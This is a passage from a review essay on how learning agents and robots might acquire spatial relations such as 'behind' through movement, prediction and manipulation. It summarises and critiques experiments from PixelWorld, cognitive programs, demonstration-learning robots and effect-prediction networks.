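If the surroundings move during a step, the next sensation is unpredictable and the network learns nothing useful about postures. If they never move, the network learns which postures are close together but can stretch the distances between them. *Unsupervised Emergence of Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (2018), an earlier version of the study, uses the example of a bottle to explain how moving the surroundings between steps corrects these distances. Moving a camera from the bottle's top to its bottom always changes the picture in the same way. When the bottle stands somewhere else, the arm must bend its joints differently to produce that change. The agent can thus discover that two different changes of posture produce the same displacement.

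To measure how well the code matched reality, the researchers first fitted the codes to the true sensor positions as closely as a linear formula allowed. They then took every pair of postures and compared the distance between the fitted codes, h, with the distance between the true positions, p:

D = average over all pairs of | |hᵢ − hⱼ| − |pᵢ − pⱼ| | ÷ (largest distance between any two true positions).

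A perfect match gives zero. The table's middle column reflects a second measure, which is large when neighbouring positions have distant codes. Results with the camera arm were broadly similar, except that the network learned a rough map even when the room moved during each step, because the walls limited what the arm could see from each posture.

The linear fit hides a distortion that can change whether an object counts as "behind" another. A network can predict equally well with a skewed map, which keeps equal steps in the same direction equal but does not preserve right angles. Suppose a viewer is at (0,0), a reference object at (0,2) and a target at (1,1.5). The target is nearer than the reference object, so by the half-plane rule it is in front. A code that adds each point's first coordinate to its second moves the target to (1,2.5), where the same rule places it behind. The researchers'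 measure would still give this code a perfect score, because the linear fit removes the skew before the comparison.

The experiments also don't show that the learner has to choose its own movements. The program picked the postures at random in all three conditions, so a second network given a recording of the same postures and sensations would have had the same training. The results support Poincaré's view that a learner needs information about movement, but not the stronger claim that it must make the movements itself.

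### From the agent's own place to a relation between objects

All these agents learned about displacements of themselves or of a scene that moved as one rigid piece. The relation between a ball and a chair changes when only one of them moves, and the agent can't cancel that change by moving itself. If the ball rolls one unit to the right, sliding the sensor one unit the same way restores the ball's readings but changes the chair's. An agent that compares whole scans would class the ball's movement as a deformation, like the stretched circle. Poincaré thought that people learn to handle such cases relatively late, by dividing a body that changes shape into small parts that each move roughly like a solid.

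To learn "behind", an agent would need to do something similar with the ball and the chair. It would have to pick out each object and find the displacement that would take it there. Undoing the chair's displacement and then applying the ball's gives the displacement from the chair to the ball. In one dimension, the ball is behind the chair if this points the same way as the displacement from the agent to the chair. In a plane, the agent also needs reliable angles. It must also treat many different displacements, long and short, as cases of one relation. Compensation gives it no reason to do so, because it distinguishes displacements but does not group them the way words do. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz named the layout of external objects as a very important next step.

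*Learning Geometric Representations of Objects via Interaction* (Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2023) describes a partial solution, an agent that recovers both its own location and that of an object it pushes. Its network turns each observation into two codes, one for the agent and one for the object. When the agent moves by a known amount a, its own code must change by exactly a. The object's code must stay the same unless the agent touches the object, in which case it must lie on the path the agent has just taken. The network isn't told when contact happens, so it infers this from how much the rest of the observation changed.

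Reichlin and colleagues prove that a network which meets these conditions perfectly, and gives different codes to different situations, recovers both true locations up to a constant shift that is the same for both. The proof assumes that the object moves only on contact, that the agent can reach it anywhere, and that each observation reveals the whole situation. Subtracting one recovered location from the other cancels the shift and gives the exact direction and distance from the agent to the object. The skew problem disappears too, because the agent receives its movements as true displacements, not joint angles. This agent therefore starts with some of the geometry that the earlier agents had to discover.

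The method handles a single object. If it worked for two, the agent could use contact to place both in its own coordinates, and then compute "behind" with only subtraction and a dot product. Pushing would then help the agent learn the relation, whereas on Poincaré's account walking and looking are enough. The method could not locate anything the agent cannot touch, such as a tower behind a hill.

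### Recent attempts

Much of the work since 2024 has been limited to the agent's own position. Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, rewarded an agent for solving mazes. The agent then found near-optimal paths in mazes it had never seen, which suggests an internal model of direction, distance and obstacles. In *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025), a network that learned to predict its own motion developed units that responded at regularly spaced places, much like the grid cells in animal brains. Fang (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision*, trained a model on random exploration of an empty grid. A simple classifier could then identify from the model which of four directions the agent faced 65% of the time, against 55% with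 an untrained network. The grid contained no objects, so the model could not learn relations between them.

Resani and Shi (2026), in *Inside-JEPA*, come closer to the missing step. Their model represents a scene as a set of objects and gives each ordered pair of objects a short list of numbers between 0 and 1. Resani and Shi tested whether these numbers would come to represent relations without any relation labels in training. They used the relations "left of", "above", "overlap", "inside" and "near", computed from rectangles drawn around the objects in the picture. After training, they matched each relation with the number that tracked it best. They scored each match by how often a pair for which the relation holds gets a higher value than a pair for which it doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

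In a simulated world of blocks, a model that learned only to predict the next state scored 0.52. An untrained version scored 0.64, because it received the rectangles' coordinates and some of its random outputs happened to follow them. Training lowered the score because the numbers for each pair settled into constant values, which were perfectly predictable but useless as a record of relations.

Resani and Shi then required the model to work out which action had occurred from the pair numbers before and after it. The model cannot do this if the numbers are constant, and the score rose to 0.73. On video of people handling objects, the same change raised the score from 0.54 to 0.63, and a model given shuffled action labels did much worse. On recordings of robots, tested on tasks absent from training, the gain was 0.08.

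These gains suggest that information about what someone did to the objects helps a model organise its representations of their relations. However, the model learned from actions that people and robots had already performed, and did not act itself. It also didn't have to find the objects, since it received their rectangles. The labels for the human videos were phrases such as "dropping something into something", which come close to naming the relation. The robot recordings are better evidence because their labels were movements of the gripper.

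The five relations don't include "behind", and rectangles in a picture don't determine which of two objects is farther away. Resani and Shi also report that their method reaches a limit with left and right. This is discouraging for "behind", which, like left and right, reverses in the viewer's frame when the viewer walks round to the other side.

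## Can a relation be learned as something to test for and bring about?

A reward can teach an agent to group displacements into relations, which learning to undo them does not. Hay and colleagues, who hold that containment is a way of interacting, trained agents based on the view that a concept consists of two kinds of small policies. Under a checking policy, the agent moves around and then signals whether the concept holds. Under a bringing-about policy, it acts until the concept holds and then signals that it does.

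### The PixelWorld agent

Hay and colleagues trained their agents in PixelWorld, a simulated grid of 20 by 37 squares, seen from the side. It has a floor and simple objects such as lines, blobs, containers and closed boxes, each made of a few squares. The agent fills one square. At every step it receives the colours of the 3×3 block of squares centred on itself, with no coordinates and no picture of the whole scene. It can move up, down, left or right, or signal yes or no.

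With such a small window, the agent has to move along an object even to discover that it is there. To tell two objects from one, it must find the first, get past it and look for another. The researchers deliberately limited the agent's vision so that success would depend on how it combined its behaviours.

A policy is a function π(a|o) that gives the probability of taking action a after observation o. A neural network with 32 internal units computes this function. The network carries information from one step to the next, so it can take into account a wall that is no longer in the window.

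The scenes come from logical formulas. One formula specifies what a random scene must contain, and another specifies which scenes count as instances of the concept. For "the agent is in a container", the second formula requires the agent to be inside a container and resting on it. The agent learns about the formulas only through its rewards.

| Task | Situation | Reward for "yes" | Reward for "no" |
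|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | The concept holds | +1 | −1 |
| Checking | The concept does not hold | −1 | +1 |
| Bringing about | The concept holds at that moment | +1 | 0 |
| Bringing about | The concept does not hold at that moment | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary moves earn nothing, except that a bringing-about agent gets an extra reward for making the concept true, which speeds up learning.

In a checking task, the right answer depends on the scene at the start. To see whether there are two objects to its right, the agent may have to climb over one, which is then on its left, but the correct signal stays the same. This would matter even more for "behind", because an agent that walked round a chair to look for a ball would reverse the relation in its own frame. It would have to report the relation as seen from its starting position.

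### One behaviour calls another

Once the researchers have trained a policy, they can add it to the actions available to a later policy, alongside the four moves. When the later policy chooses it, the earlier policy controls the agent until it signals yes or no. The later policy also observes the stored result from the last run of each earlier policy. It can therefore use an earlier policy to move the agent, to get information, or both.

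One agent had to decide whether it was in a container or only in something that resembled one, such as a container with a hole.

1. It called a behaviour that moves down until there is a surface underneath.
2. It called a check for a corner on the right. The window shows only one square on each side, so this check has to travel along the surface until it meets a wall. It found one and signalled yes.
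3. It called the matching check for a corner on the left, which also signalled yes.
4. With both results positive, the main policy signalled that the agent was contained.

Another agent had to get into a container. It started on the floor, with an intact container to its left and a holed one to its right. It called a behaviour for climbing into a container-like object on the right, which took twelve steps. It then called the same right-corner check, which this time signalled no. The agent climbed out, crossed to the object on the left, entered it and signalled success. Every scene of this type had one intact container and one defective one, so ruling out one object identified the other as intact.

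### What acting and reuse contributed

The earlier behaviours come from a curriculum, an order of training in which easier tasks come first. Hay and colleagues tried two versions. In the hand-made version, they chose which easier concepts each difficult one should build on, so that containment, for example, built on the corner checks. In the shared version, they gave every concept in a group the same 11 to 15 simple behaviours, and the agent had to find out which ones were useful. They also trained an agent that had no curriculum, only the basic moves and signals.

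For comparison, they trained a small convolutional network, the standard kind for recognising images. It received each whole scene as a still picture and could not act. For each concept, each learner trained on 50 scenes and was tested on 50 new ones.

| Learner | Correct when checking | Success when bringing about |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 79.9% | cannot act |
| Agent, no curriculum | 74.5% | 52.7% |
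| Agent, hand-made curriculum | 84.9% | 74.5% |
| Agent, shared curriculum | 80.2% | 75.0% |

Guessing would score 50% on the checking tasks. Reusing earlier behaviours helped on 14 of the 16 bringing-about tasks, and it helped most when the agent had several things to find. Asked whether there were one or two objects to its right, the agent with no curriculum scored 52.6% because it did not look for a second object. The agent with the hand-made curriculum climbed over the first object to check, and scored 90.4%. The hand-made curriculum also raised success at finding the intact container from 48.4% to 82.0%.

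The researchers also removed the basic moves from the later policies, so the policies could act only through earlier behaviours. Average scores changed by less than three percentage points, so the agents were combining behaviours they had already learned and did not need to work out new sequences of single steps.

The comparison with the convolutional network is harder to interpret. The network did better than the agent with no curriculum, which suggests that seeing the whole scene helped more than being able to act. The agent with the hand-made curriculum beat the network, but the network had no curriculum and was trained on only 50 labelled pictures, which is very few for an image network. Hay and colleagues also report the best of five training runs and, for the hand-made curriculum, the best of up to three curricula, so that agent had more chances to do well. The experiment therefore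 doesn't separate the benefit of acting from the benefit of a good curriculum.

The averages also hide that acting clearly did better on containment but had mixed results on shapes and spatial relations. A container with a hole may look almost the same as an intact one in a picture of 740 squares, but an agent feeling its way along the wall finds the hole. However, a view of the whole scene shows positions directly, while an agent with a tiny window has to reconstruct them.

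Acting had an especially large advantage in judging whether an object can be pushed. After a push, the block is still beside the agent in its window, whether both moved one square or neither moved. The agent can tell these cases apart only by a third object, such as a square hanging in the air, which shifts in the window if the block moved and stays put if it did not. In the hardest version, neither the agent nor this landmark started next to the block.

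### What the designers supplied

PixelWorld's tasks include "left of", "on top of", "between" and "inside", but not "behind". The software can put objects in several depth planes and let nearer ones hide farther ones. Hay and colleagues did not use this feature in their experiments, so their agents learned in a world where no object could be nearer than another.

Even for "left of", the evidence is weaker than the task names suggest. In the checking task "left of two objects", the agent always starts to the left of everything, whether the right answer is yes or no, so it only has to distinguish two objects from one. Getting to the right of two objects, or between them, is a better test of a spatial relation, but these tasks test only where the agent is relative to the objects.

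The agent's directions are also built in. "Left" is one of its four actions and always moves it in the same direction, because the agent cannot turn. It never has to deal with a relation that changes with the viewer's position.

The reward depends on formulas that already contain relations such as "to the right of", so the agents learned to detect and produce relations that somebody else had defined. Terekhov and O'Regan's simulated agents, by contrast, worked out displacements without any such signal. Hay and colleagues' experiments therefore can't show an agent finding a spatial relation through action alone. This is no objection to their method as an account of learning from correction, since teachers correct children in a similar way. Hay and colleagues list the work of building so many training environments as a limitation and suggest replacing part of it with rewards for curiosity.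 Their policies for bringing about relations also trained only where success was possible, so they had no way to report that something could not be done.

The method could extend to "behind". A policy for testing the relation might step to the right and signal yes if the ball then appeared to the right of the chair. A policy for bringing it about might push the ball past the chair, then return to its starting point before signalling so that the viewpoint is the same as at the start.

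### Concepts as programs

In PixelWorld, the agent began with almost no vision and had to learn its behaviours. Members of the same group later gave a system good vision and a ready-made set of simple operations, which it had to learn to combine (Lázaro-Gredilla, Lin and colleagues, 2019, *Beyond imitation*).

Pairs of pictures convey each concept. The first picture might show coloured shapes scattered over a table, and the second the same shapes with the red ones stacked on the right. The system must find a program that turns the first picture of every pair into the second. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues call such a program a cognitive program.

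The programs run on a simulated machine with an eye and a hand. Its vision system identifies objects and their properties, and a model of motion predicts what happens when an object slides across the table and hits something. The machine tries out movements on an "imagination blackboard", a visual workspace where it can move pictured objects without touching real ones. Its 24 built-in instructions include paying attention to one colour, moving the gaze, grabbing an object and repeating a sequence for every object of a kind.

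*A Model of Fast Concept Inference with Object-Factorized Cognitive Programs* (Sawyer, Lázaro-Gredilla and George, 2020) gives a ten-instruction program for making a star touch a circle. The program finds the objects, restricts attention to stars, picks one, moves the hand to it and grabs it. Then it clears the restriction, restricts attention to circles, picks one, moves the hand towards it and lets go. The star stops when it hits the circle, so the two end up touching. The program doesn't specify size, starting position or background, so it can work when all of these change.

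Some spatial notions come from how the machine directs its gaze. It has no instruction for "leftmost", but it lists objects by their distance from the point it is looking at, so when it looks at the left edge of the table, the first object on the list will usually be the leftmost one. Another learned program uses the gaze to keep track of a location. It looks at an object, moves that object away, and then carries a second object to the place where it is still looking.

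### Finding the program

There are about 63 trillion ways to put ten of the 24 instructions in order, and most of them do nothing useful. The system therefore tries likely programs first. It scores a program x, made of steps x₁ to x_L, as

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + Σ log p(xᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ)

where p(xᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ) is the estimated probability that one instruction follows another, based on the programs found so far. Grabbing often follows moving the hand to an object, so programs that contain this pair score well. If every step in a ten-step program had a probability of one half, the whole program would have a probability of 1 in 1,024. At most 1,024 complete programs can be that probable, so the search would come to it early. After each round the system updates its estimates and searches again, and the simple concepts it has found make longer programs easier to find.

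This ordering mattered most. With a limit of one million programs, a version that used only how common each instruction was learned at most seven new concepts, while the version that used how likely each instruction was to follow another learned 525 of the 546. Neural networks also helped by comparing the two pictures and predicting details such as which colour mattered. With a low search limit, having a teacher point at the relevant place raised the number of concepts learned from 148 to 524.

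In the best configuration the system learned 535 of the 546 concepts. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues give the limit for this result as one million programs, while Vicarious' *A Thought is a Program* (2019) gives three million. A handful of examples was usually enough, but too few could lead the system to the wrong program. Three pairs meant to show "move the yellow triangle to the middle" also fitted a different program, because in two of them the yellow triangle was closest to the centre. Adding a fourth pair removed the ambiguity.

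### From drawings to robots

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested each learned concept on 50 new pictures with different numbers and kinds of objects, new placements and new backgrounds. Every concept passed all 50 tests. This strong transfer to new objects relies on the vision system, which turns each picture into a list of objects, so the program hardly has to deal with their appearance. The result supports separating a relation from the appearance of the objects it relates, but it doesn't show that a learner would find this separation for itself.

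The researchers then ran five of the concepts on two robot arms, a UR5 and a Baxter. A camera on the gripper took a picture of the table, the simulated machine ran the program, and the arm carried out the moves. The objects included foam blocks, fruit and household items, although the training pictures were only simple drawings. Lemons were sorted from limes by running two learned concepts in sequence, which moved yellow objects to the left and green ones to the right.

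The UR5 succeeded in more than 90% of trials and the Baxter in about 70%. Objects slipped from the grippers, and the Baxter also had a blurry camera and imprecise movements. The researchers had arranged every starting scene so that the program already gave the right result in the machine's imagination, so the success rates measure how reliably a robot could carry out a correct plan. They are little evidence of how often the system would find a correct plan in an arbitrary scene.

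The system learned these concepts by trying out actions in a model, without a robot touching anything. The researchers supplied both the instructions and the model of how objects slide and collide. This counts against the claim that a learner must itself act on physical objects, at least for arrangements on a table. Like O'Regan and Noë's guided missile, the machine has built-in knowledge of what its actions would do. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn some of the instructions by interacting with its environment, as the PixelWorld agents did, which would join the two projects.

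The tabletop concepts include touching, stacking and moving the leftmost object, but again not "behind". The machine treats the table as a flat map. A program could place a ball further up the map than a block, which would put it behind the block for someone standing at the bottom edge. But the machine doesn't represent where a viewer stands, and the programs don't deal with objects that hide one another. The researchers left solid objects and occlusion to future work.

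### Faster search and its failures

Sawyer and colleagues sped up the search by looking first for a program that puts at least one object in the right place in every example, and then continuing from there. If there are N choices at each step and a program has L steps, a blind search has to consider about N^L programs. Splitting the work evenly among k objects reduces this to about k × N^(L/k). With ten choices, twelve steps and three objects, the number falls from a trillion to 30,000.

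In the researchers' comparison, the new version found 534 of the 546 concepts, and the earlier search found 526. The new version had a limit of 4,000 programs and typically took one minute per concept, compared with a limit of three million programs and about half an hour per concept for the earlier search. The researchers made the newer search easier by ruling out in advance any pair of consecutive instructions that none of the 546 concepts needed. They describe this as a stand-in for what the earlier system learned over several rounds.

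Half of the twelve failures came from confusing one object with another. In one concept, the object near the centre goes to a corner and the other object takes its place. When both are identical red squares, the pictures look as if the central square never moved and the other one went to the corner. The search then rejected the correct program, because its first step seemed to disturb a square that was already in place. The difficulty comes from the evidence, since a pair of still pictures shows the result of an action but may not show what the action was. An agent that had moved the squares itself, or watched someone else move them, would have known which square went where.

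### Later uses of the idea

Other researchers have kept the pairing of a test with an action but changed how a system learns each. In *Concept Learning with Energy-Based Models* (2018), which appeared soon after the PixelWorld study, a model either attends to the things that fit a concept or rearranges things until they do. Its relations include placing one thing north, south, east or west of another, or between two others. These are fixed directions, so here too the viewer's position makes no difference.

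The program approach has grown with the arrival of AI systems that write code. The system in *RAPID* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a single visual demonstration by a person to work out a testable description of the task, a set of basic actions and an environment in which to try programs. Coding agents then write a robot program, run it and revise it. The program states the task as relations between objects and fills in the geometry of the actual scene when it runs, so it can work in settings other than that of the demonstration. Some trial and error remains, but the agents respond to failures by changing the code.

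A picture can still convey the task. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) gives a robot a target image and asks it to arrange four fruits with the same relative positions and spacing. The instructions require the robot to have direct evidence that the arrangement is finished before it stops. This requirement resembles the signal at the end of a PixelWorld policy. A single target image specifies only one layout, whereas the several pairs in *Beyond imitation* let a learner work out which features of the layout matter.

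In PixelWorld, people chose which concepts the agent should learn. Later work on "predicate invention" in robot planning lets the system choose. A predicate is a yes-or-no test such as "the robot is holding the block". *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2022) describes a system that learns from demonstrations. It starts with the tests that define the goal and repeatedly adds the test that most improves a score designed to favour efficient planning. In an example with blocks, the first test it adds amounts to "holding", which eliminates plans that stack a block before picking it up. Such a system would learn "behind" only if the relation made a difference to its plans, for instance because the robot cannot reach a cup behind a box.

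Recent tasks come close to such cases. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) uses 20 demonstrations per real-robot setting, recorded while a person steered the robot. In one setting, a box must be away from the near side of the table before the robot can wipe the table, but on the near side before the robot can reach in to store the towel. In another, the robot must retrieve objects while accounting for what blocks its view.

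*SkillWrapper* (2025) prompts an AI model to propose a new test when the same skill succeeds on one attempt and fails on another, since the robot's existing tests may not capture what the skill requires. The prompt allows a test to mention at most two things. That is enough for "behind" in the intrinsic frame, but the relative frame also involves the viewer, so the system could test for it only by assuming the viewer's position.

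## How do robots learn spatial relations by moving objects?

PixelWorld defines every relation with a formula written before training. A robot that handles objects on a table can learn relations without such formulas. It can learn from a person who shows it what a word means, from recordings of its movements that its designers have paired with words, or by trying actions and finding that their effects depend on how the objects are arranged.

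### Showing the robot what a word means

Kartmann and Asfour (2023), in *Interactive and incremental learning of spatial object relations from human demonstrations*, describe the humanoid robot ARMAR-6, which starts with the names of relations but no information about their geometry. When someone tells it to place a cup behind a bottle, it answers that it has not learned the word and asks for a demonstration. The person moves the cup and says "Put it here", and the robot compares the scene before and after the move.

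The robot stores each relation as a probability distribution over the places where the target could go. It describes a place by its horizontal distance r from the reference object, its horizontal direction φ and its height h:

p(r, φ, h) = p(r, h) · p(φ)

Here p(r, h) is a joint Gaussian, or bell curve, over distance and height, and p(φ) is a von Mises distribution, which works like a bell curve for directions around a circle. The distribution for "behind" should cover a narrow range of directions, while the one for "close to" should cover a narrow range of distances and almost any direction. Distances scale with the size of the reference object, so the robot can use a demonstration with a cup to choose a position to try relative to a plate.

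Each new demonstration updates a few running totals. If xₙ is the distance in the nth demonstration, the new mean μₙ and the total squared spread Sₙ are

μₙ = ((n − 1)·μₙ₋₁ + xₙ) / n

Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ + ((n − 1)/n)·(xₙ − μₙ₋₁)²

and Sₙ/n is the variance. For direction, the robot adds an arrow of length one, pointing the way the person demonstrated, to a running sum. The sum points in the mean direction, and R, its length divided by n, measures how well the demonstrations agree. Suppose a person demonstrates "behind" three times with the same bottle, and 90° is straight behind it.

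| Demonstration | Distance | Direction | Mean distance | S | Mean direction | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 cm | 90° | 20 cm | 0 | 90° | 1.00 |
| 2 | 26 cm | 60° | 23 cm | 18 | 75° | 0.97 |
| 3 | 29 cm | 120° | 25 cm | 42 | 90° | 0.91 |

After the third demonstration, the standard deviation of the distance is √(42/3), or about 3.7 cm. Recomputing from all the demonstrations would give the same answer, so the robot doesn't need to keep the old ones.

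After a single demonstration, the robot's distribution over possible places has no spread, so it can do little but copy what it was shown. Later demonstrations widen the distribution and give the robot other places to choose from. To carry out an instruction, it draws 50 candidate places from the distribution, discards any that are unreachable, unstable or within 25 mm of another object, and chooses the most probable of the rest. If none remain, it asks for another demonstration.

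In simulation, Kartmann and Asfour tested 12 relations, including "behind" and "in front of", on ten tasks each, on a cluttered table. The robot received a demonstration only when it failed. After one demonstration, it solved 52% of the tasks it had not yet tried, about the same as a set of fixed rules such as "20 cm behind the reference object". By the end, it solved 93% of all tasks, after an average of 2.8 demonstrations per relation. It solved only 67% of the "between" tasks, often because the space between the reference objects was already full.

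A task counted as solved if the model produced a place that was reachable, stable and clear of other objects, but nobody judged whether a person would call that place "behind". A model that accepts a wider range of places finds free space more easily, so the score is a better measure of whether the robot can find room than of whether it has learned the limits of the word. The model also allows only one preferred direction per relation. If two people on opposite sides of a table each demonstrate "behind" from their own side, the two directions cancel, R drops to zero and the model treats every direction as equally likely.

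The robot updates its model using only the object's final position, so training on a recording of the same demonstrations would produce the same model. The robot's attempts matter because they determine which demonstrations it requests.

*Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2025) describes work from around 2012 that builds in more of the geometry. The agent controls a robot arm above a table of foam blocks and learns through typed conversation. Its vision system already reports, for each of three axes, whether the target is level with the reference object or to one side of it, and how far apart the two are. The agent learns only which of these facts make up a word's meaning.

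Suppose the y axis points away from the instructor. If the first example of "behind" is a block directly behind another, the agent records "aligned on x, greater on y, aligned on z". An example further to the right changes the x condition to "aligned or greater", and one further to the left removes it. After these three examples, "behind" covers everything further away at the same height, within the range of distances the agent has seen. The same examples would only widen the bell curve in Kartmann and Asfour's model, which never switches from one region to another.

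Mohan and colleagues tested "left", "right", "front", "behind", "near" and "far" by asking the agent questions about pairs of blocks. It judged 94% of 144 combinations of arrangement and preposition correctly, after an average of 3.2 examples per word. Kartmann and Asfour's test doesn't cover this kind of recognition. The agent can also use a learned relation to choose where to put a block, by moving the average demonstrated distance along the relevant axis. But it learns the words only from the instructor's perspective, and changing that perspective means moving the camera or teaching the words again. It also couldn't learn the intrinsic "behind" of a chair that faces a different way each time, because none of the facts it combines describes which way an object faces.

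### Pairing words with the robot's own movements

The instructed agent learned prepositions from its camera images. Lee, Yao and colleagues wanted the arm's movement to contribute to the meaning as well. They write that embodiment is necessary for learning spatial relations, although the networks in their own image experiments had no body and still learned to recognise "behind" in drawings.

In a simulation, the robot NICO sits at a table with two coloured cubes. It pushes, pulls or slides one of them, slowly or fast, and each movement is paired with a short description such as "slide right yellow slowly". The model consists of two autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a short code and then reconstruct the input from it. One processes the descriptions, and the other processes the arm's joint angles together with features of the camera image. During training, an extra penalty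 pulls the code for a movement towards the code for its description. The model can then turn a movement into words by encoding the movement and decoding the result as language, or turn words into a movement by encoding the words and decoding the result as a movement.

Lee and colleagues combined twelve types of action with twelve arrangements of cubes to make 144 patterns. They trained the model on 108 and held out 36. The model described all 144 correctly. When it had to produce joint angles from a description, its average error was about half a percent on both the training and held-out patterns.

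The result is weak evidence that the robot learned a spatial relation. The cubes always stood in the same two positions, so "left" was the name of a place and the robot never had to compare the cubes' positions. The arm's joint angles also differ depending on which position it reaches for, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the model could read the position from those angles alone. A lookup table linking a few arm postures to the two words would therefore have been enough to use "left" and "right" perfectly. Moving both cubes to the robot's right would have been a harder test, because the robot would then have to reach to its right for the "left" cube.

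The researchers also never ran the predicted movements, even in simulation, because small differences in where the hand touches a cube can change where the cube ends up. So the experiment shows that the model reproduced joint angles, but not that it could push the left cube when asked. The original movements came from a program that calculates joint angles for a desired hand position, not from trial and error by the robot. Vision-language-action models also pair words with recorded movements, but they use far more data.

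### Learning which arrangements make an action work

Both of these methods depend on people to supply the words and decide when a relation holds. In an older approach, *Understanding space*, Sjöö proposes that agents learn spatial concepts from success and failure at tasks, and links "on" with attachment, support and control of location. In *Learning spatial relations from functional simulation* (2011), Sjöö and Jensfelt trained models to predict such functional relations, including protection and confinement, from physics simulations. Sjöö's thesis, *Functional understanding of space*, then modelled "on" as support and "in" as containment, and used these models to help a mobile robot search for objects.

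Fichtl and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Object Relationships which determine the Outcome of Actions*, had a simulated robot arm learn from the results of its own actions. When a cup was out of reach, the arm pulled a tray, which often brought the cup closer if it was standing on the tray. Across 6,453 arrangements of tray and cup, the pull brought the cup within reach 17% of the time. The robot judged whether the cup was within reach using a test it had learned from its earlier attempts at grasping, so nobody had to label the scenes as "on" or "not on". A small neural network then learned to predict from the objects' positions whether a pull would work, and was right about 81% of the time.

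The researchers supplied the arm movements and the vision system that separates the objects. The robot learned a practical version of "on", meaning roughly "will come along if I pull". Such knowledge may not be available outside the task in which it was learned. Fichtl and colleagues cite a study in which 18-month-olds failed to group scenes of support together, although babies learn before age one to pull a cloth to get the toy on it.

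### Predicting what an action will do

Fichtl and colleagues chose in advance which outcome mattered. A robot can also learn by predicting everything its actions do to an object, as in *Joint Discovery of Object and Action Symbols through Effect Prediction for Robotic Manipulation Planning* (Kilic, Kartal and colleagues, 2026).

1. A simulated arm explores. It pushes an object, or picks it up and puts it down, moving it 20 cm in a random direction. It does this 1,000 times with each of five objects: a ball, a cube and a long block in three orientations.
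2. The system records a depth image of the object, the arm's joint angles and the effects. The effects are the object's path, the force on the wrist and the contact inside the gripper.
3. One network compresses the depth image into three bits, and another compresses the movement into five.
4. A third network receives only these eight bits and has to predict the whole course of the effects. Training adjusts all three networks to reduce the squared error of the prediction.
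5. A planner looks up the predicted effect of each action and searches for a sequence that takes the object to its goal.

The bits come to represent categories because there are so few of them. Three bits can distinguish at most eight kinds of object. If the ball and the cube shared a code, the network would have to predict the same result when the arm pushed either one, and it would be wrong about one of them because only the ball rolls. Encoding a difference that never changes an outcome does not reduce the error, so training does not push the network to use a bit on it.

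Kilic and colleagues then had the robot stack familiar objects on a block. It succeeded in 40 to 70% of trials, depending on the object, compared with 17 to 38% for Diffusion Policy, a method that learns movements directly from examples. For a new object, the robot tried three random actions and chose the existing category whose predicted effects best matched the results. It grouped a ring with the cube because the ring doesn't roll freely. Using the depth image alone, the network had grouped the ring with the ball.

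These categories describe single objects, and Kilic and colleagues leave relations between objects to future work. Other members of the group had already extended effect prediction to relations in Ahmetoglu, Celik and colleagues (2023), *Discovering Predictive Relational Object Symbols with Symbolic Attentive Layers*. Their network computes a bit sᵢⱼ for every ordered pair of objects and uses it to decide whether information about object j should enter the prediction for object i:

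hᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ · mⱼ

Here mⱼ summarises object j and the action, and the network uses hᵢ to predict what will happen to object i. Suppose block A stands on block B and the robot lifts B. If the bit for A and B is 1, the prediction for A includes information about B's movement. Without that information, when the bit is 0, the network fails to predict that A will rise too. Training therefore favours setting the bit to 1 for stacked blocks, although the network is never given a definition of a stack. The network has four such bits for each pair, so it could learn four different relations.

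With two to four blocks on the table, the network's prediction error was 1.35 cm, against 1.86 and 2.38 cm for two earlier designs. Ahmetoglu and colleagues then examined what the bits represented. The codes for single blocks depended mainly on the type of block and whether it was above or below the one the robot grasped. One of the four relations was active only for blocks lined up along one axis of the table, which in this simulation mostly meant they were in the same stack. No code was specific to a block's position along the other axis, because that position did not help with prediction.

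Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data*, used relations of this kind to plan. The robot had to bring every block to within 5 cm of its goal. Planning with the learned bits succeeded 62% of the time when one action was enough, and 22% when the goal was five actions away. Letting the planner consider less likely outcomes raised these figures to 72% and 29%. The system did best with another network that predicted positions without rounding anything to bits. This network checked the plans and took over the search when they failed, which raised success on five-action problems to 60%. Dogangun and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to imperfectly learned relations and partly to random exploration, which rarely produces the situations that long plans need.

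### Does effect prediction leave out "behind"?

When a robot lifts a tray, a cup on the tray goes up with it, but a cup behind the tray or to its left stays where it is. A network that predicts the result must therefore distinguish "on" from the other relations, but it doesn't need to distinguish "behind" from "left of". Ahmetoglu and colleagues' finding about sideways position is an example of this. The choice of relations in other work is also consistent with this. In *Learning spatial relations between objects from 3D scenes*, by Fichtl, Alexander and colleagues, the relations that serve as conditions for actions are "separate", "on top of" and "inside".

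If a robot pushes a box away from itself, the box will hit a ball behind it. The relation that predicts this collision is "in the path of the push", which matches the robot's "behind" only when it pushes straight ahead. The robots in these studies also had little chance to learn "behind" from pushing, because they either only picked up and placed blocks or explored one object at a time.

Being "behind" something has a more regular effect on reaching. Fichtl and colleagues (2012) also tested a cereal box standing between the arm and the cup, where it blocked the reach but not the view. The robot had to learn when pushing the box sideways would let it grasp the cup. In 16,361 random arrangements, the push helped only 6% of the time, about a third as often as pulling the tray did, so a robot exploring at random will rarely come across a useful example. A learner that always predicted failure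 would be right 94% of the time, so the researchers trained on equal numbers of successes and failures.

Even a perfect result here would not mean the robot had learned "behind". A robot can easily reach over a low book to a cup behind it, but it may be unable to grasp a cup close beside a box because its gripper has no room for its fingers. The robot needs the category "in my way", which overlaps with "behind" when obstacles are tall and distances are short.

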